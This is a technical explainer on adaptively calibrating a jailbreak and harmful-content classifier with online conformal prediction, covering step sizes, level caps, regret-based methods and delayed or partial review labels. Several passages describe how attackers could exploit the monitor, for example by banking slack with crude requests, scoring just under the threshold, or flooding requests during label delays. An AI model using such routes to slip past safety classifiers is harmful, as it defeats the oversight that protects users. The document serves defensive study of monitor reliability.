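|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 18.99 | 19 | 81 |
| 0.005 | 2.79 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 1.17 | 1 | 81 |

At a step size of 0.05, a single miss closes the service for about 19 hours. At 0.0005, chance misses alone will almost never close it, but a new technique can get about 19 extra requests through before it closes.

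Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels in their experiments while still adapting to visible changes. Their target was 10%, so their starting allowance was 20 misses. With a 1% target, the same step size gives a starting allowance of only two. An operator who wanted similar stability would need a step size of around 0.0005 and would have to accept the larger number of excess misses.

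They also offer some theory for choosing the step size. If conditions change at random according to a fixed pattern, they can bound how far the miss rate typically strays from the target at a single step. The step size that minimizes this bound is proportional to the square root of the average change in the ideal level between steps. This supports using larger steps when conditions change faster, but the bound is too loose to help at a 1% target. Even if nothing changes and the calibration scores are ideal, a step size of 0.005 gives a bound of 5 percentage points on the typical (root-mean-square) error. The assumption of random change also doesn't fit an attacker who chooses when to release a new technique.

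### Losses other than misses

Some misses do more damage than others. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the update from misses to any bounded loss. Their method, rolling risk control, adjusts a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases:

new setting = old setting + step size × (loss − target)

The signs are reversed from the earlier update because a higher setting means more caution, whereas a higher level means less. Suppose the target average loss is 0.01 and the losses are the same as earlier, 1 for a missed request for weapons help and 0.2 for a milder miss. The serious miss then lowers the level by 0.00495, as before, and the milder one lowers it by only 0.00095.

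The proof uses the same cancelling sum. Feldman and colleagues show that the average loss after T steps differs from the target by at most a known constant divided by T, for every possible data sequence and not just with high probability. The bound requires that some high setting always brings the loss below the target and that some low setting always brings it above. For a classifier, blocking everything meets the first requirement. The second is needed only for the side of the bound that limits excessive caution.

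Under the theorem, the operator can also choose how the level translates into a threshold. Feldman and colleagues use this freedom to make their prediction intervals widen faster when conditions change sharply. Instead of jumping from the lowest calibration score to blocking everything, an operator could move the threshold gradually below that score as the level fell below 0.001. This might catch the new technique while still letting many benign requests through. The service must still block everything at some level, and lowering that level weakens the guarantee. If full blocking began only below a level of −0.02, the number of misses could exceed 1% of T by almost seven instead of almost three.

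Rolling risk control can handle several losses at once by giving each its own setting. Feldman and colleagues tested this on a system that estimates distances from a car's camera images. They wanted intervals that covered the true distance for 80% of pixels on average, with coverage at the centre of the image dropping to 60% or below in no more than 10% of frames. When they controlled only the average, centre coverage dropped that low in about 17% of frames. Controlling both reduced this to 9.9% and raised average coverage to 85.6%, so the intervals were more cautious than the 80% target required.

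An operator could apply the same idea to jailbreak techniques. Reviewers would identify the technique behind each confirmed harmful request. Each technique would have its own level, updated only after requests that used it, and the service would apply the lowest threshold to all traffic. The service wouldn't need to recognise a technique when a request arrives, as it would if it calibrated separately for each technique. Once a technique had its own level, the number of misses would stay below three plus 1% of the requests using that technique.

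The drawback is that the allowance for a rare technique would take a long time to recover. If a technique appeared in five requests a day, two early misses would close the service until the classifier had caught 18 more requests of that kind, which would take more than three and a half days. With many techniques, the service would often be closed because of at least one of them, so the approach is more plausible for a few broad kinds of harm than for a long list of jailbreaks.

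### Steps that shrink over time

If attacks have been stable for months, one miss is little reason for a large adjustment. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, let the step size shrink over time and move the threshold directly instead of moving a level. For harm scores between 0 and 1, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.99 times the current step size, and each catch raises it by 0.01 times that size.

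They first prove that with a fixed step size, the threshold never settles. Even if every request comes from the same distribution and the classifier doesn't change, the threshold will reach values that catch every harmful request, and values that catch none, infinitely many times. These extremes can still be very rare. In the running example, which adjusts the level instead of the threshold, the level would have to climb from 0.01 to 1 before the classifier flagged nothing, and that takes 19,800 catches even with no misses.

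With suitably shrinking steps, the threshold converges to the correct value when the data are stable. The steps must shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum but slowly enough for the steps themselves to have an infinite sum, so that the threshold can always travel as far as it needs to. The method keeps a guarantee for arbitrary data as well. After T harmful requests, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

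(B + first step size) / (current step size × T)

where B is the largest possible score.

This guarantee weakens as the steps shrink, because the current step size is in the denominator. In their main experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the step size at step t to 1/t^0.6. With scores between 0 and 1, the bound is then 2/T^0.4, which is 3 percentage points after a year of the example's harmful requests. That would allow a miss rate of 4%, about the rate that the new jailbreak produced with a fixed threshold. The bound would take more than 15 years to fall to 1 percentage point.

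The method also becomes slow to react. After a year the step size is about 0.0018. If a new technique then scores 0.3 below the current threshold, the classifier must miss it about 166 times before the threshold falls far enough. With the fixed step size of 0.05 that Angelopoulos and colleagues used for comparison, the threshold would fall that far after seven misses.

Their answer is to reset the step size to a larger value when the data seem to have changed, and they prove that the long-run guarantee survives if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast. They compared all three versions on more than 3,000 time series, with a target miss rate of 10%. The last column shows how often the prediction set contained every possible value, which is the equivalent of blocking everything:

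| Step size | Average miss rate | Share of steps with an unlimited prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Shrinking | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Shrinking, with resets | 11.5% | 0.5% |

Shrinking the steps cut the equivalent of full blocking by more than a third while keeping the miss rate on target. Adding resets cut it further, but the miss rate then exceeded the target. In this test, the step size reset after 10 misses or 30 catches in a row. That rule wouldn't suit a 1% target, where runs of 30 catches are normal. The step size would keep resetting and hardly shrink.

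In a test on electricity demand, the fixed step size did better on one measure by keeping the miss rate over any 1,000 steps closer to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that this apparent strength comes from overcorrection. After a few unlucky misses, the fixed-step method produces an unlimited prediction set, which cannot miss and so brings the recent miss rate back toward the target. That criticism is fair when misses happen by chance, but an operator may well want a strong reaction when they come from an attacker who has found a weakness.

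*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that some of this overcorrection is unavoidable. An ideal threshold that missed each harmful request with a probability of exactly 1% would miss about 365 requests over a year, with a standard deviation of 19 from chance alone. The fixed-step rule allows at most 2.79 misses above 365, so it has to correct for chance misses as if an attack had caused them.

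One measure of a method's performance on stable data is the number of harmful requests that it catches and an ideal threshold misses, or the reverse. If the permitted excess of misses grows at least as fast as the square root of T, a method can keep this count to the order of the square root of T. No method can do better in general, since it has to learn the right threshold from data. If the permitted excess grows more slowly, the count must be higher. For a constant excess, such as the fixed-step rule's, the count grows in proportion to T, so the method's outcomes keep differing from the ideal threshold's on a steady share of harmful requests however long it runs.

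Shrinking the steps isn't optimal either. Gui and colleagues achieve the optimum more simply, by using an ordinary split conformal threshold and overriding it only when the running total of misses is about to break the limit. If the limit were half the square root of T, the operator would tolerate about 95 extra misses in a year, or five standard deviations, so chance alone would almost never shut down the service. But an attacker with a reliable new technique could get dozens of extra requests through before the override took effect, compared with fewer than three under the fixed-step rule. For a classifier meant to block help with weapons, those misses could easily matter more than several hours of downtime.

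### Every miss has to be seen at once

All the bounds in this section assume that a reviewer labels every harmful request, including those the classifier missed, before the next harmful request arrives. This is a very strong assumption for a harmful-content classifier, because missed requests look like ordinary traffic. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for stock prices, because the day's true volatility is known by the next day.

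Gibbs and Candès's method needs the true label at each step, and they leave labels that arrive late or in large batches as open problems. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that labels in production safety systems typically don't arrive in real time, and leaves fully online conformal methods to future work. None of the experiments described in this section used a harmful-content classifier.

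If labels arrive late, the threshold stays too high while further attacks get through. If they never arrive, the identity still holds, but it covers only the misses that reviewers found. If an operator reviews only blocked requests, every labeled attack is one the classifier caught. Each of these labels raises the level, so the rule keeps loosening the threshold while the recorded miss rate stays at zero.

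## Limiting misses over short periods

Even if a reviewer labels every harmful request immediately, the miss rate can meet its target over the long run but be far above it for a week. Suppose that for 100 days attackers send only crude requests, 100 a day, and the classifier catches all 10,000. Each catch raises the level by 0.00005, so the level climbs from 0.01 to 0.51 and the threshold moves from the tenth lowest calibration score to the 510th. Then every attacker switches to a technique that the classifier can't detect. Each miss lowers the level by 0.00495, so 103 requests in a row can get through before the service flags everything, which takes just over a day at the same rate of requests. The miss rate over the whole period is 103 in 10,103, or 1.02%, which is almost exactly on target.

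The burst could happen without a new technique, because with the threshold at the 510th lowest score, the classifier would miss about half of any attacks that resemble the calibration set. The quiet period is also plausible. If the calibration attacks come from a skilled red team, ordinary harmful requests may well be easier to detect, and the level will keep rising as long as this holds.

The identity behind the long-run bound applies equally to any window, meaning any unbroken run of harmful requests:

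misses in window = target × requests in window + (level at start − level at end) / step size

In the running example, the level stays between −0.00395 and 1.00005, so the misses in a window can exceed 1% of its requests by up to 200.8. A week of 700 harmful requests could therefore have up to 207 misses, a miss rate of nearly 30%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that the rule forces the average back towards the target only when the prediction set contains everything or nothing, which for a classifier means blocking every request or none. Between those extremes, misses that the target allows but that don't occur can accumulate.

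### Capping the level

A simple remedy is never to let the level rise above the target:

new level = the smaller of the target and [old level + step size × (target − miss)]

The cap can only lower the level, so the identity becomes an inequality. The misses in a window are at most the target share plus (level at start − level at end) / step size. The level is now at most 0.01 at the start and still at least −0.00395 at the end, so misses exceed the target share by at most 0.01395/0.005, or 2.79, in a window of any length. The uncapped rule gives this limit only for periods that begin at launch. Like the original bound, the limit holds against adaptive attackers.

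An operator who finds this too strict can choose a higher cap:

| Highest level allowed | Most misses above 1% in any window | Most misses in a week of 700 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.79 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 4.79 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 10.79 | 17 |
| No cap | 200.8 | 207 |

A cap of 0.01 causes more false positives because it keeps the threshold at or below the tenth lowest score. Without the cap, the rule would have raised the threshold during the 100 quiet days and blocked fewer benign requests. The cap also makes full blocking more common. If the calibration scores are perfectly representative, chance misses close the service for about 40 minutes a day (2.8% of the time), compared with 26 minutes without the cap. The average miss rate falls to about 0.7%, which is lower than the target requires.

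The cap doesn't stop attackers from sending crude requests to make room for successful ones. It only stops them from saving up that room.

This bound is derived from Gibbs and Candès's identity, and a brief search found no published version of it. The closest result it found was *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026), which keeps the level between 0 and 1 and adds terms to the identity to correct for whatever those limits cut off. A ceiling of 1 does almost nothing to limit accumulated misses. With a floor of 0, each time the level would have fallen below zero, up to 0.79 of a miss could be left uncorrected. These amounts would add up, and the long-run guarantee would fail. An operator should therefore limit the level only from above.

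Gui and colleagues keep the running total of misses within a band on both sides of the target. A band of constant width also limits excess misses in every window, because the excess can't be larger than that width. But enforcing the lower edge would mean deliberately letting harmful requests through whenever the classifier had missed too few. The cap instead discards the surplus that builds up when misses stay below the target.

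### Why low regret doesn't mean few misses

Methods designed for sudden change usually promise low regret, which is a different thing from a limited number of misses. Regret is a method's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed level, chosen with hindsight. The loss in question is the pinball loss. For a harmful request, let b be the highest level at which the classifier would still catch it, and let x be the level in use. With a 1% target, the pinball loss is

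- 0.01 × (b − x) if x is at most b, so that the classifier catches the request
- 0.99 × (x − b) if x is above b, so that the classifier misses it.

The loss is 99 times as large when the level is too high as when it is too low by the same amount. A request that only just gets through adds very little to the loss, although it may do as much damage as any other that gets through.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) gives an example in which a method has no regret but misses every time, despite a 50% target. The setting needed to avoid a miss alternates between 0.5 and 1, and the method chooses 0.4 and 0.9, which is always 0.1 too low. Its average pinball loss is 0.05, while the best fixed setting averages 0.125. (The paper prints 0.1 and 0.25, leaving out a factor of 0.5 from its definition, but this doesn't change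 which loss is lower.)

The same thing can happen with a 1% target. Suppose attackers alternate between a technique that the classifier catches at levels up to 0.2 and one that it catches at levels up to 0.8. A method that always sets the level 0.001 too high misses every request, with an average loss of 0.00099. A fixed level of 0.2 catches every request, but its average loss is 0.003 because it is more cautious than the second technique requires. The method that misses every request therefore has lower regret.

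*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a rule like the Trivial Predictor, which meets the target without using the data, can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Regret is therefore useful for ruling out such methods.

Ramalingam and colleagues show that low regret implies the right miss rate if cases are independent draws from one smooth distribution and the method ignores each case's content. An attacker who changes techniques breaks the first condition. For arbitrary sequences, the paper uses swap regret, which is low only when regret is low separately on the cases judged at each threshold. Under a smoothness condition, low swap regret is equivalent to meeting the target at every threshold the method uses. This would rule out a service that alternates between blocking everything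 and blocking nothing. But cases judged at one threshold may be spread over a whole year, so low swap regret doesn't limit the miss rate in any one week. The smoothness condition also fails if an attacker sends many copies of one request, because the copies all get the same score.

### Running several step sizes at once

Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, avoid having to choose a single step size. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), works as follows:

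1. Run eight copies of the basic rule, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128.
2. Set the level to a weighted average of the eight copies' levels.
3. When a label arrives, calculate each copy's pinball loss and multiply its weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive constant. Copies with larger losses lose more weight.
4. Share a small fraction of the total weight equally among the copies, so that a copy that has done badly can recover quickly.
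5. Update each copy's level according to whether that copy would have missed the request.

After the 100 quiet days, a copy at a level of 0.51 with the largest step size would flag everything after five misses, while one with a step size of 0.005 would take 103. How quickly the average follows depends on how fast the weights change.

Gibbs and Candès tested DtACI with a 10% miss-rate target on simulated data whose mean jumped back and forth, first by small amounts, then by large ones, then by small ones again. DtACI raised its average step size soon after the large jumps began and lowered it when they ended. AgACI, an earlier method that gives old and recent losses similar importance, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it again. On stock prices, DtACI's miss rate over 500-day windows varied about as much as it would if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of being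 a miss. The paper shows recovery after a shift in graphs but doesn't report how many steps it took.

They also checked whether DtACI merely swung between too much caution and too little. When they grouped the stock results by the level in use, the miss rate was close to 10% in most groups, which suggests that DtACI was finding suitable levels.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker at a 1% target. For windows of a length chosen in advance, Gibbs and Candès bound the average pinball loss relative to any sequence of levels, and the bound is looser when the levels change more. Their theorem requires the largest step size to be slightly above 1, but the largest in their experiments is 0.128. For a week of 700 harmful requests, the resulting bound on average excess loss is at least 0.6, even if attacks never change. Blocking everything gives a loss of at most 0.01 per request, far below 0.6,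 so the bound provides almost no useful guarantee.

DtACI also loses the basic rule's hard limit. Each copy responds to the misses it would have made, so the actual misses no longer cancel out in a single sum. Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate reaches the target if η and the shared fraction of weight shrink to zero, but shrinking them makes the method rely more on old data. They recommend keeping both roughly constant and accepting a small bias in the long-run rate.

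The theorem treats the data as fixed in advance, which corresponds to an oblivious attacker. The regret bound for the averaged version should also hold against adaptive attackers, because that version makes no random choices and the bound covers every possible sequence. However, converting regret into a miss rate assumes that b varies randomly with a smooth distribution. An adaptive attacker who has located the threshold can violate this assumption by sending requests that score just below it.

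### Copies with limited lifetimes

DtACI's bound is good for one window length at a time, and an operator doesn't know how long the next attack will last. Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), the main method of Bhatnagar and colleagues, handles all lengths at once by continually starting new copies:

1. Start a new copy with each labelled case. Its lifetime is proportional to the largest power of two that divides the case's number, so the copy started at case 96 lives 32 times as long as the one started at case 97.
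2. Let each copy adjust its own threshold, with steps that shrink as its past corrections accumulate.
3. Compare each copy's pinball loss with that of the combined method over the copy's lifetime, and give more weight to copies that do better.
4. Use the weighted average of the active copies' thresholds.

Copies started after a change use no data from before it, so they can adapt to it quickly. The number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

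The regret over every window of k requests is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)), where D is the range of possible thresholds and T is the total number of requests. This holds for any data, including an adaptive attacker's. With scores between 0 and 1, however, the bound for a week in the running example's first year is about 1,350, which is more than the total loss of 693 from missing all 700 requests by the widest possible margin.

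The method's guarantees for the miss rate need more assumptions. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove a long-run bound for a variant that picks one copy at random, and the bound depends on how smoothly the copies' weights change. They obtain the target miss rate over every window only under assumptions about the data distribution, which an adaptive attacker has no reason to satisfy. Even under those assumptions, the error grows with the amount of change in the window.

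In their main experiments, they measured how far the miss rate strayed from a 10% target in the worst window of 20 steps. These are the averages for 4,227 daily time series, in percentage points, with two different forecasting models:

| Method | Gradient-boosted trees | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal prediction, using all past scores | 46.6 | 61.4 |
| Gibbs and Candès's method, adjusting the level | 30.8 | 39.7 |
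| Gibbs and Candès's method, adjusting the threshold directly | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| SAOCP | 21.3 | 17.2 |

Some of this error is chance, since a 20-step window should contain only two misses. Much of the improvement came from adjusting the threshold directly instead of choosing a level within a list of old scores. This matters in the running example, where choosing a level can't produce any threshold between the lowest calibration score and a threshold that blocks everything.

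Bhatnagar and colleagues also switched between clean and heavily corrupted images every 500 steps. SAOCP stayed closer to the target at these switches than the earlier version of DtACI. However, the results are moving averages over 100 images, which blur the first few errors after a switch.

SAOCP may be poorly suited to a 1% target. Each copy divides its corrections by the size of its earlier ones, so its first correction is equally large after a catch or a miss. At the recommended setting, that correction is 58% of the score range. With a 1% target, the first result for nearly every copy is a catch, so the copy starts by raising its threshold sharply. New copies start with no weight, which limits the effect, but the experiments don't show how well this works when misses are rare.

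### Recomputing old scores

Moving the threshold faster doesn't help much if the calibration scores themselves are out of date. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recalculate all of them after each new label. Their method is for predicting numbers:

1. Add the new case to a window of recent cases and drop the oldest, keeping about 250.
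2. Update the prediction model to fit the cases in the window.
3. For each stored case, calculate the error that the model would have made if that case had been left out of its training data.
4. Use these revised errors to form the next prediction interval, and adjust the level with the basic rule, DtACI or SAOCP.

Retraining the model separately for every stored case would be very slow, so Jun and Ohn use models such as kernel ridge regression, for which a formula directly gives the error on each case when it is left out. With 250 stored cases, an update took 1.4 milliseconds with the formula and 2.9 seconds with retraining.

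In one simulation, the relationship being predicted changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 steps. With the basic rule and a 90% coverage target, the method covered 90.5% of outcomes. The same type of model without retrospective adjustment covered 95.5%, but its intervals were about 43% wider. For a classifier, wider intervals correspond to more false positives. Jun and Ohn define recovery time as the number of steps until coverage returns to the target, but their graphs average coverage over 250 steps, so a short failure would hardly show.

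They prove only long-run coverage. With the basic rule, this guarantee holds against an adaptive attacker for the same reason as before, but it sets no tighter limit on misses in a bad week.

Using the method on a jailbreak detector would mean updating the detector with each confirmed harmful request and rescoring the whole calibration set. The formula wouldn't work for a fine-tuned language model, though it could work for a ridge regression on the model's internal features. A more basic problem is that rescoring 999 familiar attacks keeps their scores consistent with the current detector, but they still aren't examples of the new technique.

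### A hard limit around a faster method

An operator can combine the capped rule's guarantee with any of these methods, because the proof of the cap requires only that the service block everything once the allowance of misses runs out. Until then, the operator can use any method to set the threshold.

The operator would track the basic rule's allowance separately, never let it exceed two, and block everything whenever it was below 0.2. The number of misses in any window could then exceed 1% of the harmful requests in that window by at most 2.79, whether the operator used DtACI, SAOCP or a fixed threshold the rest of the time. A maximum allowance of ten would raise that limit to 10.79, but the operator would block everything less often. Like the cap, this combination is a derivation that no experiment has tested.

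A faster method would help mainly against new techniques that score only slightly below the current threshold, because it could lower the threshold far enough to catch them before the allowed misses ran out.

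## When labels arrive weeks late

The limits derived so far hold only if a reviewer labels each harmful request before the next one arrives. Suppose instead that reviewers label every harmful request, including the ones the classifier missed, but each label arrives two weeks after the request. At 100 harmful requests a day, the service handles 1,400 of them before the first label arrives.

If attacks never change, this delay does little harm. Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, and his colleagues call someone who supplies labels late a slow teacher, and someone who supplies only some of them a lazy teacher. Gammerman and Vovk (2008) report in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* that the error rate largely stays close to the chosen level when labels are late or incomplete, provided that all examples are independent draws from one distribution.

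Such draws are exchangeable, so an old label is as informative as a new one. The operator in the running example could wait two weeks for labels, or do without them, because the 999 calibration attacks would still be representative. A new jailbreak breaks exchangeability, and only the labels that haven't arrived yet contain any information about that jailbreak.

### Splitting the requests into separate sequences

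El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study the case in which every label arrives exactly τ steps late. They use this update:

level for request t + τ = level for request t + step size × (target − miss on request t)

The update splits the requests into τ interleaved sequences, each with its own level. Within a sequence, each request's label arrives before the next request. If τ is 5, for example, the label for request 1 sets the level for request 6, whose label sets the level for request 11, while requests 2, 7 and 12 belong to a separate sequence. Setting τ to 1 gives the undelayed rule.

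The earlier proof then applies to each sequence separately. El Halabi and Brandt add up the results, and if every sequence starts at level L, their long-run bound becomes

|misses/T − target| ≤ τ(max(L, 1 − L) + γ) / (γT)

where γ is the step size and T is the number of harmful requests. This is τ times the undelayed bound. In the running example it is 278,600/T, or 7.6 after a year, which is useless because a miss rate can't exceed 1.

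As before, the limit on too many misses is much tighter than the two-sided bound. By the same argument as for the undelayed rule, each sequence can exceed its target share by at most (0.01 + 0.00495)/0.005, or 2.99 misses. Over 1,400 sequences, the excess can reach 4,186. (The slightly tighter limit of 2.79 derived earlier for 999 calibration scores reduces this to 3,906.)

Interleaving also reacts slowly, because each label corrects only one of the 1,400 levels. When the example's new jailbreak raises the overall miss rate to 3.95%, about 55 sequences record a miss in the first two weeks, and their thresholds drop to the fifth lowest score. The other 1,345 keep the old threshold. Each sequence gets one request every two weeks and records a miss on one in 25 on average, so it typically takes about a year to record its first miss.

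El Halabi and Brandt's own set-up adapts faster than the running example because they also continually replace the calibration scores, which all the sequences share, with the most recent ones. The running example's calibration set is fixed, so only the levels can adapt.

### Correcting a single level as labels arrive

An operator can instead keep one level for all requests and apply each correction as soon as its label arrives. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, analyse this variant in an appendix. Their proof tracks a second, hypothetical level, which is where the level would stand if every outstanding label had already arrived. The earlier identity holds exactly for this hypothetical level:

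misses = target × T + (starting level − hypothetical level) / step size

The remaining step is to find how low the hypothetical level can go:

1. The classifier can miss a request only if the actual level is at least zero.
2. At that moment, up to 1,399 earlier requests are still waiting for labels. If all of them were misses, the hypothetical level is 1,399 × 0.00495 below the actual one.
3. The new miss lowers it by another 0.00495, so it can't fall below −1,400 × 0.00495, or −6.93.

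The excess is therefore at most (0.01 + 6.93)/0.005, or 1,388 misses. This is a third of the limit for interleaving, because interleaving's 1,400 separate levels each have a starting allowance of two misses, while a single level has that allowance only once.

Step 1 relies on the service blocking everything when the level falls below zero. Tu and Giesecke's method instead falls back on a large but finite prediction set, which can still miss, so they need an assumption about how often that happens and an extra term in the bound. Wang and Simeone's *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a similar bound for a fallback that can't miss, using a rule that moves the threshold directly. Both papers allow the delay to vary up to a maximum, which is more realistic for human reviewers than a fixed delay.

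The table compares the two updates for different delays. The last column shows the average number of misses, beyond one a day, that the new jailbreak causes before its first label arrives.

| Delay | Requests awaiting labels | Most excess misses, corrected on arrival | Most excess misses, interleaved | Extra misses from the new jailbreak before the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 100 | 101 | 299 | 3 |
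| One week | 700 | 695 | 2,093 | 21 |
| Two weeks | 1,400 | 1,388 | 4,186 | 41 |

The limits depend on how many harmful requests arrive during the delay, and attackers control that number. If they sent 1,000 a day instead of 100, a two-week delay would leave 14,000 requests unlabelled, and the limit for corrections on arrival would rise to about 13,860.

### Misses before the first label

Over two weeks, the new jailbreak produces about 55 misses instead of 14, hence the figure of 41 extra misses. The choice of update doesn't affect these extra misses, because a larger step size, a weighted average of several copies, or a copy started that morning would all set the threshold using labels from before the jailbreak existed.

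The worst case is much larger than 41. If every attacker switched to a technique that gets through unless the service blocks everything, all 1,400 requests would succeed before the first label arrived, which is 1,386 more than the target allows. The limit for corrections on arrival is 1,388, and no update rule could guarantee a limit more than two misses lower unless it sometimes blocked everything before there was any evidence of an attack.

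An operator who wants fewer early misses therefore has to get labels sooner or set a lower threshold in advance. Cutting the label delay from two weeks to one day reduces the extra misses from 41 to 3, a larger reduction than any change to the update could achieve.

### Too much correction, then too little

Late labels also keep the service closed for too long. In the new jailbreak example, suppose that corrections are applied when the labels arrive, the step size is 0.005, and the number of misses is always average. Suppose also that the misses score below all the calibration attacks, so only full blocking stops them.

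The first labels arrive on day 14, and within a day the level falls below 0.001 and the service blocks everything. Labels for the previous two weeks' misses have yet to arrive, and each one lowers the level further. By day 29, the level is about −0.2. It then rises by only 0.005 a day, so the service keeps blocking everything until about day 70, nearly eight weeks after it started.

When the service reopens, the labels that arrive over the next two weeks all come from the period when the classifier caught everything. They keep raising the level, to about 0.07, which moves the threshold to roughly the 70th lowest calibration score. The classifier would then miss about 7% of familiar attacks and most uses of the new technique, until the labels for those misses arrived and the service closed again.

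Capping the level at the target prevents this second error. If each correction is made when its label arrives and the delay is fixed, the cap also extends the limit of 1,388 excess misses to any window, by the same argument as in the case without delay.

A smaller step size helps with the first error and does relatively little harm when labels are late. At a step size of 0.00005, the starting allowance grows from 2 misses to 200, so the limit rises from 1,388 to 1,586. The 41 extra misses would then lower the threshold only from the tenth lowest score to the seventh. If the new technique scores just below the old threshold, a few small adjustments like this could catch it without closing the service. If only full blocking stops it, the smaller step size just delays the closure by a couple of months.

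### How long an old label stays useful

A label that is two weeks old may still describe today's attacks well. El Halabi and Brandt address this by extending to late labels Gibbs and Candès's bound on the error at a single time, which assumes that conditions change at random. If the ideal level is the one that would put the miss rate exactly on target, the average squared gap between the miss rate and the target is at most

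C × (1 + γ)/γ × (average change in the ideal level over τ steps) + Cγ/2

where C is the most that the miss rate can change per unit change in the level. For perfectly representative calibration scores, C is about 1.

Like the undelayed version, this bound is too loose for a 1% target. If the ideal level changed by an average of 0.001 in two weeks, a step size of 0.005 would give a bound of 45 percentage points on the typical error. The step size that minimises the bound, about 0.045, would still give 21 points. But the formula does show that the effect of a delay depends on how much conditions change before the labels arrive.

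El Halabi and Brandt compare delays across processes by dividing each delay by the process's memory, the time over which past errors remain informative about future ones. In their simplest case, the correlation between two prediction errors k steps apart is e^(−k/M), where M is the memory. When a label arrives after a delay τ, the remaining correlation is therefore e^(−r), where r = τ/M. If a jailbreak's popularity faded with a memory of 100 days, a two-week delay would give a ratio of 0.14 and leave a correlation of 0.87. If attackers abandoned techniques faster and the memory were five days, the ratio would be 2.8 and the correlation only 0.06.

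They tested the ratio on simulated prediction errors, mostly in runs of 7,000 steps, with a 10% miss-rate target and delays of 1 to 40 steps. They scored each method on the width of its prediction intervals plus a penalty for misses, and chose a step size for each setting after seeing the results. The effect of the delay varied with the type of error:

- When errors were independent, the delay made no difference, as the exchangeable case would suggest. Larger steps only made the intervals worse, by up to 7%.
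- When each error depended on the previous one, the ratio explained performance far better than the delay alone, reducing the unexplained scatter by 79%. Large steps worked best at ratios well below 1, and very small ones once the ratio passed 1.
- When the size of the errors rose and fell in clusters, the reduction in scatter was 46%. When conditions switched at random between two states, it was only 9% to 27%.

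The second result seems to conflict with the single-time bound, which favours larger steps when conditions change more during the delay. But the bound is only an upper limit on one kind of error, and the simulations also penalised wide intervals. The simulations are the more useful guide for an operator because they suggest that reacting strongly to out-of-date labels does more harm than good.

A sudden new jailbreak is closer to another of El Halabi and Brandt's tests, in which the average error or its spread jumped. A single jump has no definable memory. Longer delays generally made coverage drop further, but it didn't always take longer to recover. After the largest jump in the average error, coverage took 131 steps to recover with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. They suggest this may be because they selected larger step sizes for long delays. An operator couldn't choose the step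 size that way, because doing so requires knowing what the attack looks like.

### When reviewers can follow only some cases

Waiting for a label takes resources, because somebody has to keep the case open, store its records and follow up reports. Wang and Simeone suppose that an operator can follow at most K pending cases at once, and that the label is lost for any case the operator stops following. Their method works as follows:

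1. If the service is blocking everything or nothing, the result for a harmful request is already known, so the operator doesn't follow the case.
2. Otherwise, the operator draws a random follow-up period for the case. If there is room, the operator follows it until the label arrives or the period ends.
3. When a label arrives, the operator divides the correction by the probability of drawing a follow-up period at least that long. If only one case in 20 would have been followed long enough, its correction counts 20 times.

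The weighting in step 3 makes the corrections right on average, apart from the cases lost because there was no room. If the operator knows only the maximum delay, D, the bound is lowest when they follow each case for the full D with some probability p and otherwise ignore it. The expected miss rate over T requests then differs from the target by at most

(K + 1)/(pT) + exp(−K × h(pD/K)), where h(x) = x − 1 − ln x

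plus a term that depends on the range of scores and the step size. A higher p gives more labels, which shrinks the first term, but it also makes it more likely that no room is left for a new case, which the second term accounts for. The formula requires that pD be no more than K.

These are the best values for the running example after a year, without the extra term and treating every request as a harmful one:

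| Cases followed at once | Share of cases to follow | Bound on the gap from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07% | 27 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.25% | 14 percentage points |
| 100 | 4.9% | 6 percentage points |
| No limit | 100% | 4 percentage points |

Following 100 cases instead of 1,400 weakens the bound surprisingly little, although none of these bounds guarantees a 1% target within a year. Wang and Simeone show that a capacity proportional to the logarithm of T/D is enough for the gap to shrink at the same rate as with unlimited capacity. In the example, that logarithm is only 3.3. But the constant can be larger even when the rate is the same, and with four cases the bound is seven times as large. The bound also holds only on average over the operator's random choices. With ten cases, each observed miss would count 400 times, so the threshold could swing widely in any single run.

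Wang and Simeone tested the method on tumour images, question answering, image classification and choosing wireless beams. In the tumour test, the target was to miss 10% of tumour pixels, and labels took 32 steps on average to arrive. Following only the most recent cases failed almost completely when the operator could follow just one or two at a time, because the operator dropped nearly every case before its label arrived. That approach reached the target only when the operator could follow eight or more, whereas the random method came close with fewer.

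Another version uses the known distribution of delays to decide how long to follow each case. It worked better when delays were independent, but its average loss approached twice the target when long delays came in clusters. The version that assumes only a maximum delay stayed close to the target, so it is the safer choice for human review, where a backlog would delay many labels together.

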